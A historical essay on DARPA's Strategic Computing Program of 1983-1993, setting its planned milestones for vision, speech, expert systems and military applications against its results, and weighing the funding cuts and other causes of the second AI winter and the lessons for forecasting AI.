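# DARPA's Strategic Computing Program in Accounts of the Second AI Winter

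## What the program promised in 1983 and what it delivered

Between 1983 and 1993, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing (SC), a program to build intelligent machines. DARPA officials planned to advance computer chips, computer design and artificial intelligence (AI) software together, so that each would be ready when the others needed it. They expected the program to produce machines that could see, understand speech and plan. The fullest history of the program, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), concludes that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but credits it with some remarkable technical successes.

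An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointed expectations. Historians usually date the second one from 1987 into the 1990s, and SC often appears in their accounts, partly because of its dates, as a case of promises that outran results. Readers can check that description because DARPA put its promises in writing, many of them with numbers and dates.

### Kahn, Cooper and the Japanese

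Expert systems caused the most excitement of any AI technology in the early 1980s. They imitated a specialist's decisions by applying if-then rules, which a programmer wrote by hand after questioning the specialist. The system compared these rules with the facts of a case and "fired" those that applied. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the program's founding plan, gives examples of successful systems ranging from medical diagnosis to locomotive maintenance. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, recalls that work on images, speech and ordinary language also looked very promising at the time.

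Robert Kahn, who had helped build DARPA's computer network, the ARPANET, had directed the agency's computing office since 1979. He thought that the lean budgets of the 1970s had left university laboratories with more talent than they could use, and that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready to advance. In September 1982 he proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years. Most of the money would go to what he called the technology base, general research that could later support many kinds of applications. He did not want to say in advance exactly what those applications would be or when they would arrive, and he liked to point out that Lewis and Clark would not have needed to make their trip if they had known what they would find.

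Kahn's superior, DARPA director Robert Cooper, believed in the idea but did not think he could sell it in that form. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper had sounded out members of Congress and their aides, who advised him to come back with a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper took this to mean military applications, with milestones leading to them. Kahn's next draft, in May 1983, gave applications $130.5 million out of $689 million, but Cooper was still dissatisfied. That September, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, lead a rewrite.

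Competition from Japan also helped Cooper make his case. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a state-backed effort to build a new kind of computer for AI, and work began the following year. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take the lead in a technology invented in the United States. Congress took the warning seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year.

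Cooper and Kahn did not share the alarm. They had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the Japanese threat to argue for the program. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told the historians. President Reagan signed the appropriation on December 8, 1983. The Fifth Generation therefore helps explain why Congress funded SC, but it is a poor guide to what worried Cooper and Kahn, who designed the program.

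### The plan of October 28, 1983

Kahn contributed a diagram to the finished plan that shows the program as a pyramid. The bottom layer is infrastructure, made up of networks, research computers and services for making experimental chips. The next layers, in ascending order, are microelectronics, computer architectures, and the "intelligent functions" of vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. The military applications are above these, just below the overall goal of a broad base of machine intelligence technology. Kahn expected progress in the lower layers to lead to progress in the upper ones.

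Cooper contributed the order in which the layers set requirements for one another. In the final text, the applications set the requirements for the intelligent functions, the functions set them for the architectures, and the architectures set them for the chips. The planners called this "pull". Time lines in the appendices, running from 1984 to 1993, show when results from each layer should pass to the next. The arrangement pleased everyone who had to approve it, but it meant that a contractor designing a military system had to count on components that nobody had yet invented.

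To explain why the armed forces needed such machines, DARPA told a story about a radar designed to track aircraft automatically and ignore decoys. In a recent conflict, enemy pilots who had the same radar approached in groups of four and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but the troops could not program it into the radar themselves. Programmers at home had to write new software and fly it out, which took several days even as an emergency effort.

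AI researchers call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system fails badly on inputs its designers did not foresee. DARPA's planners offered expert systems as a solution, since a user can change a list of rules more quickly than a conventional program. But someone still has to notice that a rule is missing and write it, and until then an expert system handles a new tactic no better than the radar did.

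The three applications named in the plan gave each of the services a reason to support the program. *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, matches robotic vehicles to the Army, the "pilot's associate" to the Air Force and battle management software to the Navy.

The planners gave their most exact figures for the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), a reconnaissance vehicle that would travel up to 50 kilometers across country, at up to 60 kilometers an hour, with nobody aboard. It would plan a route from digital maps, find its position from landmarks, avoid unexpected obstacles, identify targets on arrival and report back. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, the planners estimated that navigation would take an expert system of about 6,500 rules, firing at 7,000 rules a second. The expert systems of 1983 averaged about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second.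 They estimated that vision would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 million to 40 million. The vehicle's computers were also to take up no more than 6 to 15 cubic feet and draw less than a kilowatt.

So rules had to fire roughly a hundred times faster, and the computers for vision had to be between 250 and 3,300 times faster. These were rough guesses, and in places the planners came close to admitting it. They wrote that their figures for rules per second were for comparison only. Later in the same chapter, they put the vehicle's long-range vision needs at a trillion operations a second, ten to a hundred times the first estimate. They had to extrapolate from modest experiments. In one, a university robot steered itself down a corridor with obstacles, but it needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved.

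The Pilot's Associate was to be a set of expert systems in the cockpit that would take over routine chores, detect failures early and advise on tactics. Its pilot would train it, and it would exchange some of what it learned with the associates in other aircraft. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, processed perhaps 100 times faster than was then possible. The pilot would talk to it, so it would have to recognize the speech of someone wearing a face mask, under the stress of combat, in noise of up to 115 decibels.

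For the Navy, DARPA proposed a battle management system for a carrier group. It would estimate the enemy's intentions, propose courses of action, simulate and rank them, explain the ranking to the commander, and then write and distribute the operation plan. After each phase of the engagement, it would revise its own rules based on what had happened. The planners estimated that it would need about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion a second to understand the commander's English. This project could build on expert systems that DARPA and the Navy were already testing aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*.

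The planners wrote that SC's schedule would stay open to new opportunities and technologies, unlike a closed "PERT" chart. PERT, a scheduling method developed for the Navy's Polaris missile submarines, lays out every task in a project and the order in which the tasks must be done. The planners also reserved the right to swap applications, for instance to build an underwater vehicle in place of one on land, and they left the budget blank after the third year. These caveats are a reason to judge the program less strictly by its time lines, but the time lines still matter. The main text lists "functional objectives" with a fiscal year against each, and Cooper had insisted on dates because he expected Congress to care about them.

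### The record, component by component

DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. Roland and Shiman calculated a total of $1,000,417,775.68 for the whole program by adding up two lists of payments that the Defense Department released in 1998 after Roland filed a freedom-of-information request. This total is best read as about $1 billion, because the lists do not show whether the sums are obligations or actual expenditures, and secret funds also passed in and out of the budget. Elias Kallis, a former director of program management in DARPA's computing office, guessed that these secret flows roughly cancelled out.

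The table sets DARPA's targets beside the results, which for the most part follow the judgment of Roland and Shiman.

| Component | Target in the 1983 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, by 1988; 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992; all in real time | Goals met or exceeded overall; 1,000 words at 95% accuracy by 1987, but at ten times real time |
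| Natural language | Understanding of paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats by 1988; conversation with a planning assistant by 1990 | Goals met or exceeded; applications in military and commercial use |
| Vision | Matching of landmarks to maps in simple terrain by 1988; reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992 | Well short; no dependable way of turning image data into a coherent scene |
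| Expert systems | General-purpose tools for 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second | No general-purpose system; useful ones for particular planning jobs |
| Computer architecture | Machines with 1,000 processors; a trillion operations a second in signal processing by about 1990 | Massively parallel machines on sale from 1986; the trillion-operation goal reached later |
| Microelectronics | Pilot lines for radiation-resistant gallium arsenide chips, at 100 or more wafers a week | Transferred to the missile defense program in 1984 |
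| Autonomous Land Vehicle | 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Cancelled; research continued on other vehicles |
| Pilot's Associate | Spoken advice and automated chores in combat aircraft | Some useful components; never entered service |
| Naval battle management | Forecasts, options, simulations and operation plans for a carrier group | Two expert systems in use for planning and analysis |

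The verdicts in the right-hand column come from the historians Roland and Shiman. DARPA commissioned their book but withdrew its support before they finished. It never gave them the full access to records it had promised, and they found many of their best documents in the garages and attics of former employees. They had no evident reason to flatter the agency, but on technical matters they relied a good deal on people who had worked in the program, most of whom were proud of it.

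Speech recognition was the program's clearest success. It reached a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1987, slightly ahead of schedule. But the system took ten seconds to process one second of speech, which was too slow for a pilot to use, and the planners had made real-time input the goal of the whole speech effort.

The program also failed in vision, even though it delivered the faster hardware that its planners thought the field needed. They had written that progress in vision for navigation had been "severely constrained by lack of adequate computing hardware". The best-known machine to come out of the program was the Connection Machine, built by a start-up called Thinking Machines, which finished the full prototype by the end of 1985, well ahead of schedule. It had some 64,000 very simple processors working at once, but each handled only one bit at a time, so the number is not comparable with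 the 1,000 general-purpose processors in the plan. Researchers used the machine successfully on problems such as the flow of fluids. In vision, the shortage of computing power had hidden a lack of ideas. Researchers could now process millions of data points, but they had no algorithm that would consistently assemble those points into a picture of what the vehicle was looking at.

The program never produced the "generic" expert system that Kahn had hoped for, a single shell of reasoning software into which a user could load the rules of any trade. The shell had to chain rules together, reason with uncertain facts, and let separate modules share partial results on a common "blackboard". Researchers had versions of each technique, but DARPA's contractors could not make them work together in one product. Programs written for a single planning job did much better, which is why the Navy got something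 it could use.

The ALV needed both vision and expert systems, and shortfalls in both held it back. Its nearest successors were the NavLab vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Roland and Shiman, as of 2002 none of them could do what the plan had promised for the ALV, though all were far more capable than any autonomous vehicle of 1983. One drove with the help of a laptop computer unrelated to SC. Some of the projects in the table also lost money or support before their target dates, through budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 and under Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. The table therefore does not measure technical difficulty alone.

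### Did DART pay for it all?

Defenders of the program can also point to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), software for planning military transport. It was not in the 1983 plan, but DARPA added it to SC's applications during the program. Roland and Shiman write, without citing a source, that DART "is said to have" contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything spent on AI during SC. A much larger claim goes back to a 1990s US Department of Commerce report on the economic effects of AI, according to which DART's use in the Gulf paid back all the US government's investment in AI research over 30 years.

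The two versions differ enormously in how much government spending DART is supposed to have repaid. Supporting either one would require a dollar value for what the tool saved and a total for what the government had spent, but people who repeat the claim generally give neither figure.

The dates also weaken the claim about savings. According to the Wikipedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, two companies, BBN and ISX, showed officers an early version in July 1990. They formally proposed the project in November, built a working prototype within eight weeks and delivered it to the US Transportation Command as Operation Desert Storm began in January 1991. American forces had been moving to the Gulf since August 1990, so DART could have saved money only on the later part of the buildup, the fighting and the journey home. Military planners plausibly found it valuable, and going from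 proposal to working prototype in eight weeks is impressive, but the claim about savings has no visible basis in accounting.

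## How AI funding was cut, and whether the cuts caused the winter

By the time DART was used in the Gulf War, DARPA had cut its AI research and then restored much of the money. Short histories of AI often treat two separate rounds of cuts as one. In 1986, to reduce the deficit, Congress and President Reagan cut SC along with much of the federal budget, and computer architecture lost far more than AI. From late 1987, Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI funding because he thought AI was a poor investment. Only the second round reflected a judgment about AI, and by then the commercial market for AI was already in trouble.

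### The deficit cuts of 1986

DARPA had planned to spend $95 million on SC in fiscal 1985 and $150 million in 1986. It spent only $68.2 million in 1985, largely because it had moved its work on gallium arsenide chips, and some other work, to the missile defense program. For 1986 the administration asked for $142 million. The Senate Armed Services Committee recommended cutting $42 million, but a group of senators led by Jeff Bingaman, Edward Kennedy and John Glenn restored the money.

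Strategic Computing (SC) lost funding to efforts to reduce the federal deficit. Congress ordered a general reduction in defense research, which cost DARPA $47.5 million. Then, in December 1985, Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts meant to balance the federal budget by 1990. The act cut $11.7 billion from fiscal 1986, which was already under way, and half of that came from the Defense Department. Reagan exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defense program, so the rest of the department absorbed their share too. SC's budget for the year fell to $116 million, of which Congress had earmarked $12 million for a new computing center at Syracuse University.

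The deficit left DARPA with less money, but SC lost so much of its funding partly because of choices made by DARPA's own leaders. The agency's computing offices took 62 percent of the cuts to its technical offices. James Tegnalia, the acting director in 1985, cared more about weapons than computers and had started to hold back SC money before Reagan signed the act. In 1987 DARPA spent $40 million on an armor and anti-armor program that Tegnalia favored, and $100 million on an aerospace plane that appealed to the new director, Robert Duncan.

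Within SC, the architecture program had lost nearly half its budget by 1987. The AI program lost about 8 percent in 1986 and regained more than that the next year. AI projects still suffered indirectly. Carnegie Mellon bought one autonomous vehicle instead of five, and the ALV and battle management teams never got the parallel computers they expected. Some insiders later blamed these cuts for SC's failure to achieve more. They may be right about the projects that went without machines, but not about vision, which remained unsolved even on faster computers.

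### Schwartz waits for the wave

Schwartz (spelled Schwarz on Wikipedia), a mathematician turned computer scientist from New York University, arrived in September 1987 with a theory about how to spend research money. He distinguished "swimmers," who pick a destination and struggle toward it whatever the currents, from "surfers," who watch for a good wave and ride it. He considered SC's planners swimmers because they had picked machine intelligence as their destination and kept going.

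An IBM executive had told Schwartz that the company had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. Schwartz considered the government's programs "a drop in the bucket" next to such sums. He wanted to put DARPA's money into technologies that were already moving fast, where a small amount could have a large effect.

He thought AI was progressing too slowly. He believed it was possible in principle, but that computers were still too slow to run the algorithms it needed, and that existing algorithms worked on small problems but failed on large ones. In his view, the field needed new ideas, which a crash program could not produce. He compared pursuing AI to rowing to the moon, where adding more rowers does not help.

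The two objections led to the same budget, because more money for architecture might eventually resolve the first, but more money for existing AI projects would not resolve the second. Schwartz was especially critical of expert systems. In an article for a 1987 encyclopedia of AI, he argued that they succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, with no general principle behind them. If he was right, the general-purpose expert system that two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, were building for DARPA could not work.

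Neither company managed to build it. This supports Schwartz, though less strongly than it might, because he told both companies to expect no further funding after their current contracts expired. But Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, also concluded that human developers would have to fit the parts together, at least in the near term.

Contractors remembered the reviews as brutal. Richard Fikes, who led the work at IntelliCorp, recalled that Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and made each project leader stand at the other end and justify the project's funding in fifteen minutes or less. "It was Kafkaesque," Fikes said. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon presented measurements of three years' progress in speech, language and autonomous driving, and Schwartz replied that he "didn't see any new ideas". But Edward Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

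The table compares the two rounds by fiscal year. The last AI figures cover the whole computing office, including its ordinary research budget as well as Strategic Computing.

| Budget | Deficit cuts | Under Schwartz and after |
|---|---|---|
| SC total | $142 million requested for 1986, $104 million available after the earmark; $102.3 million in 1987 | $132 million in 1988, the program's peak; under $100 million by 1990 |
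| Architecture | Nearly $40 million in January 1986, under $25 million by August; $20.7 million in 1987 | About $20 million a year for developing parallel machines |
| AI | $21.5 million cut to $19.8 million in 1986; $22.9 million in 1987 | Office-wide AI and robotics: $47 million in 1987, under $31 million in 1989 |
| Expert systems | $3.6 million in 1986, then rising | $5.2 million in 1988; $3 million by 1990 |

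AI and robotics therefore lost about a third of their money in two years. Schwartz ended the ALV but raised funding for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicles. He also started programs on machine learning, computational logic, and neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. He was interested enough in neural networks to write an essay on neuroscience and AI for *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' journal.

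The cuts did not last long. Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems in operation or at the prototype stage, and argued widely that he could fund AI research for a decade for the price of one bomber. Simpson did not persuade Schwartz, who left in September 1989, but he did persuade Craig Fields, who had earlier pressed Schwartz to cut even more and was by then DARPA's director. Fields restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991, though the program was less ambitious than before.

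### From intelligent machines to fast ones

SC as a whole did not recover its original purpose. Stephen Squires, who ran the architecture program, had become absorbed in building a parallel computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. In 1989 he drafted a plan for a second phase of SC. It kept the pyramid of the 1983 plan but moved machine intelligence from its own layer into "software". DARPA never released the 1989 plan.

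At the same time, several federal agencies were working on a joint program in high-performance computing, which aimed to develop very fast, mostly parallel machines. Squires helped write its strategy, which borrowed much from SC but left out AI and stressed networks. The new program's applications were "grand challenges" such as forecasting the weather and designing drugs. This reversed the "pull" of the 1983 plan, because Squires and his colleagues already had the computers and looked for tasks that suited them. Scientific calculations could be divided among thousands of processors far more easily than most AI programs could.

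High-performance computing was also much easier to fund. For fiscal 1992 the White House asked for $638 million across the government, nearly five times SC's funding in its peak year. President Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act in December 1991.

Meanwhile Congress was pressing DARPA to show products, and that pressure damaged at least one AI project that seemed to be going well. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed impressively demonstrated the Pilot's Associate. Soon afterward DARPA moved the project out of SC and ordered the Air Force to aim for a finished product on existing computers. The engineers turned to safer technology. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially a success, but Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. DARPA harmed the project by demanding results too soon, without cutting its budget.

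DARPA published no annual report on SC after 1988. Fields did not mention the program by name at the budget hearings of March 1990. In 1991 the agency split its computing office in two, with AI in one half and fast computers in the other. SC's accounts closed on June 30, 1993. Nobody gave Congress a formal explanation of what had become of machine intelligence. In Roland and Shiman's words, DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The lack of an official verdict may be one reason why imprecise versions of the story have lasted.

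### Checking the usual story

Pamela McCorduck, who co-wrote the 1983 book on the Japanese threat with Feigenbaum, later wrote that Schwartz cut AI "deeply and brutally", "eviscerating" SC. "Deeply and brutally" is defensible, since a third of the budget is a deep cut and Fikes would probably not have objected to "brutally". "Eviscerating" is misleading if it refers to money, because SC had its largest budget ever in fiscal 1988, which began only weeks after Schwartz arrived. It is more accurate as a description of what happened to the program's purpose.

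SC did not cancel new spending on AI in 1988, although Wikipedia's *AI winter* has said so for years. The claim may come from Schwartz's refusal to extend the two big expert system contracts, but he also began new AI programs, and his office still had nearly $31 million for AI and robotics in 1989. He cancelled the ALV, and DART came only after he had left, although some retellings say that both survived his cuts.

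### The worst case of 1984

At the height of the boom, some AI researchers were already worried about a slump. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on whether expectations were too high at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the transcript in *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985).

McDermott began with a worst case in which, within five years, SC "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". The Fifth Generation gets nowhere, every start-up fails, large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest, and researchers rename their projects to avoid any link with AI. He noted that "some" people called this the "AI Winter", so he was not claiming to have invented the term. The phrase echoed "nuclear winter", and someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant a time when nobody would fund nuclear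 weapons. He did not think his worst case, or even a milder version, was very likely.

Later accounts often credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, but of the two, only Schank was on the panel. Schank thought large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, was calmer. He expected government funding to continue for some time because it was hard to start but tended to keep going.

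Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that by the end of the decade McDermott's disaster scenario was happening "just as described". This overstates the scenario's accuracy. DARPA did cancel its autonomous vehicle, most of the start-ups failed, and Texas Instruments left the field. But SC faded away after its best-funded year instead of collapsing, and Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived by selling services. McDermott also had the government programs failing first, whereas the commercial market was falling before DARPA turned against AI. Schank was closer on the order of events, although Schwartz had his own reasons and did not need company presidents to persuade him.

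### Why the winter came

The quality of the technology matters more in explaining the winter than the high promises that many AI researchers blame. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) says the first lesson of the expert systems boom is that researchers should be careful about their claims, because their excitement ended in a winter for research as well as business. High promises certainly made the disappointment worse, but companies would probably have forgiven the exaggeration if the systems had paid for themselves.

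The most famous success was XCON, an expert system that worked out the parts needed to fill a customer's order at the computer maker DEC. It began with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM. Few companies could afford that, and many found they had to hire new experts for programs they had bought to replace experts. The systems were also brittle and could not learn.

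Senator adds that companies had little use for general-purpose shells without rules, because most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge of a particular trade. DARPA had asked Teknowledge and IntelliCorp for this kind of shell. The commercial market and SC ran into much the same problem, so each could have failed independently of the other.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Lisp was the programming language that most American AI researchers used, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run it quickly. Sun and other manufacturers of general-purpose workstations had caught up in speed, at much lower prices. By a common estimate, an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. The collapse is weaker evidence that AI failed than it first appears, because customers could run the same AI programs on cheaper machines. But it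 ruined some of the best-known companies in the business, and investors were unlikely to distinguish their failure from a failure of AI.

Federal austerity fits the dates less well. The deficit cuts of 1986 largely spared AI, and they cannot explain why private investors left. *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (Hendler, 2008) is often cited for the view that several causes combined. The dates and sums favor that view over any account that starts with DARPA.

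Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Schwartz took office a year later. By 1985 companies were spending about $1 billion a year on AI, according to Senator, and other estimates are higher. Schwartz's cuts took about $16 million a year out of AI and robotics, or 1.6 percent of Senator's figure. SC's entire 1988 budget would have been only 13 percent of it. The corporate figure is rough, and attendance measures interest better than funding, but the cuts were so much smaller than corporate spending that better numbers would be unlikely to change the comparison.

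The length of the winter also makes it harder to blame DARPA, because a brief funding cut at one agency explains less of a longer slump. Fields restored much of the AI money within about three years, but conference attendance did not reach its low point until around 1999. In 2014, Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dated the end of the second winter to 1993. Its editors have since moved the end to 2000, and Haigh describes a slump of two decades.

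Haigh, who has a reputation as a skeptic about AI winters, mainly doubts the first one, in the 1970s. He points out that the leading computing society's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, which is hard to reconcile with a field in decline. He calls the second winter the real one, but with qualifications. In South Korea, for instance, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. He has found no evidence that American universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

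The best argument for giving DARPA a larger share of the blame is the effect of its cuts on university laboratories. Most of the billion dollars that corporations spent on AI went to their own AI departments, so it could not replace lost research grants. DARPA had also helped to train new researchers, and it estimated in 1988 that SC had contributed to 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. Barry Boehm, who succeeded Schwartz, was skeptical about AI when he arrived but came to believe that the field's survival depended on DARPA. He reached this view after visits from Feigenbaum, Schank and other leading researchers. They had an obvious interest in persuading him, but they were probably right that their laboratories had few other sources of funding.

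DARPA had also helped to create the boom. It had funded the development of the language used to write XCON, and Haigh describes the whole episode as a government-funded bubble. That description is hard to reconcile with 1985 spending, when companies spent roughly fifteen times as much on AI as DARPA spent on all of SC, but early public money can have an influence out of proportion to its size. The record best supports the limited charge that DARPA worsened the winter for universities after it had begun in the market. Graduate students and postdocs had the most to lose because they depended on new grants.

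## What the missed milestones teach about forecasting AI

What SC's missed milestones teach about forecasting depends partly on how the planners arrived at their dates.

### Where the dates came from

Cooper wanted time lines in the plan, but Conway lacked the expertise to draw them up. Kahn agreed to supply them, although he found the rewritten plan so inflammatory that he insisted it carry no author's name. According to Roland and Shiman, he asked experts across the country where their fields might be in five or ten years with appropriate funding. Most came from the research community DARPA already supported. They were told to be ambitious and stress the possibilities, but to stay realistic. DARPA then worked their answers into a coordinated set of time lines for the whole program.

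Asking researchers where their field might go shows what they hope to do, but it is a poor way to make a schedule. They will describe something close to the best case, and a member of Congress looking at the finished chart would probably take it for the expected case. The experts also had a financial reason to sound hopeful. SC was new money on top of DARPA's existing computing budget, so optimism could win a laboratory a grant without taking money from other laboratories. Even an honest expert would probably have leaned the same way, because people who spend their careers on machine vision tend to think it will work.

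The planners also acknowledged, in a July 1983 draft, that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman point out that people may anticipate a breakthrough but cannot say when it will come or what it will look like. So the managers of the military applications could rely on the research to arrive on time only if it was not very challenging. Otherwise they needed a fallback built from existing parts, and a vehicle built that way would not "pull" the technology forward.

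### When everything has to arrive together

DARPA described the time lines for the program's layers as "interlocked". Interlocking helps people coordinate, but it also lets one late part delay everything above it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an autonomous vehicle needs a vision system, navigation software and a compact computer, and that each has a 70 percent chance of arriving on time. If these chances are independent, all three have a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, chance of arriving on time. Each part's manager can truthfully report that the part will probably be ready, even though the vehicle will probably be late. For the vehicle to have a 70 percent chance of being on time, each part would need a chance of about 89 percent. If each part's chance stays at 70 percent and fitting them together is a further step with the same independent chance, the vehicle's chance drops to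 about 24 percent.

SC's parts were not independent, since they shared a budget and some computers. Suppose the budget is equally likely to be good, giving each part a 90 percent chance of success, or bad, giving each part 50 percent. Each part still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three succeed rises to about 43 percent. If the parts always succeed or fail together, it reaches 70 percent. Competition for the same money can instead lower the chance, because one project may succeed at another's expense. In the extreme case where no two parts ever fail together, the chance that all three succeed is only 10 percent. Both effects were probably present in SC, because the 1986 cuts lowered the whole budget but fell much harder on architecture than on AI.

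Roland's claim goes further than the arithmetic. He agrees with Cooper that managers can run a project like the Apollo spacecraft to a plan, because the components are in hand or within reach and more money can bring a lagging one back into line. But when nobody has invented the components yet, he writes, "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance." For basic research, he would aim for a broad range of capabilities and leave the integration to others, which is close to what Kahn wanted in 1982.

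Roland's rule is a convincing account of the ALV, but it is hard to apply in advance. Kahn and his experts believed in 1983 that vision and expert systems were within reach, so the rule would have helped them only if they had already known they were wrong.

The plan also may not have received a fair test. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on SC, and the review in Issues in Science and Technology calls the question of what DARPA would have achieved by sticking to the original design unanswerable. *ARPA and SCI*, a later review of the same book, largely dismisses this concern. It argues that the robots and expert systems failed because they were hard to build or needed computing power that did not exist, and that the managers had little to do with it. That explanation fits the vision work better than it fits the projects that never got their parallel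 computers.

### What contemporaries noticed

In *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985), Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at Xerox, called the program ambitious and "basically sound", though perhaps overscheduled and troubled by problems of definition. He was right to worry about the schedule, but "basically sound" describes the work on speech and parallel computers better than it describes the pursuit of machine intelligence.

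The Pentagon had heard similar doubts a few months earlier. A task force under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg endorsed SC's applications in the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), but its members disagreed widely, mainly about when the applications could arrive. They contrasted a typical laboratory demonstration, which had 100 rules and a day to respond, with a life-or-death military system, which would need 10,000 rules and have to respond in one second. They also warned that acquiring the rules might cost more than everything else combined, and DEC and other companies learned from experience that rules were expensive.

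Two members dissented more sharply. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA thought. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on toy problems or problems not yet ready to be solved. He recommended backing powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. This may be the best forecast anyone made about SC, as makers of Lisp machines soon lost business to such computers. But it was easier to make than the forecasts of Kahn's experts, because Brooks was following a trend already under way.

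Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed out of concern about nuclear war, worried instead about trusting computers with critical military decisions. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, whose assessment Computers and People (1985) reprinted, did not object to the technology base or doubt that AI was important. But American missile-warning systems had already raised false alarms over a moonrise, a flock of geese and a training tape on the wrong drive, and people with common sense had caught the errors in time. The three wrote that expert systems had less common sense than a small child, so an unanticipated event could set off a bizarre reaction.

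They were arguing about danger, so the missed milestones do not show whether they were right. But their reason for distrusting the machines was also a good reason to distrust the schedule. If common sense draws on experience in ways nobody can list beforehand, writing more rules will not supply it. They also noticed that researchers who fail to give a machine "understanding" tend to redefine the word, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has met a forecast.

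### Wrong, or only late?

Many readers take SC as one more case of a habit that AI researchers cannot shake. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, names the program among several past booms and traces overconfidence to four fallacies:

- Treating success at a narrow task as a step along a continuum toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.
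- Assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, when seeing and walking have often been harder to automate than chess.
- Describing programs with words such as "learn" and "understand", which suggest more than the programs do.
- Supposing that intelligence is all in the brain and can do without a body.

The first fits SC well. DARPA's planners planned to go from a robot in a corridor to a vehicle crossing open country, and from expert systems for single trades to one that would serve any trade. The second fits only in part. People see and understand speech without effort, but SC failed at vision and had its clearest success in speech. The fourth seems to explain little about why particular dates slipped.

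The fallacies are also more useful for explaining optimism than for predicting when a technology will arrive. In mid-2021, Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, but OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year.

Others think the goals were sound but the computers were too weak. The planners estimated that vision already needed about a thousand times more processing than was available, and they expected faster circuits to speed up ordinary single-processor machines by at most 20 to 30 percent a year. At that rate a thousandfold gain would take 26 to 38 years, which is why they bet on parallel machines. Mitchell's history gives this view some support, since neural networks had existed for decades before large data sets, fast parallel chips and better training methods let them scale.

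In October 2005, 12 years after SC's time lines ended, five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's Grand Challenge, a race over about 212 kilometers of the Mojave Desert. Stanford University's winning entry averaged about 31 kilometers an hour. A year earlier, no vehicle had traveled more than about 12 kilometers. The finishers covered four times the distance planned for the ALV, but their mission was much easier. DARPA gave them the route as a list of satellite-navigation points, mostly along desert roads and tracks, while the ALV was supposed to find its own way and scout for targets. Their average speed is also not directly comparable with the ALV's planned top speed of 60 kilometers an hour.

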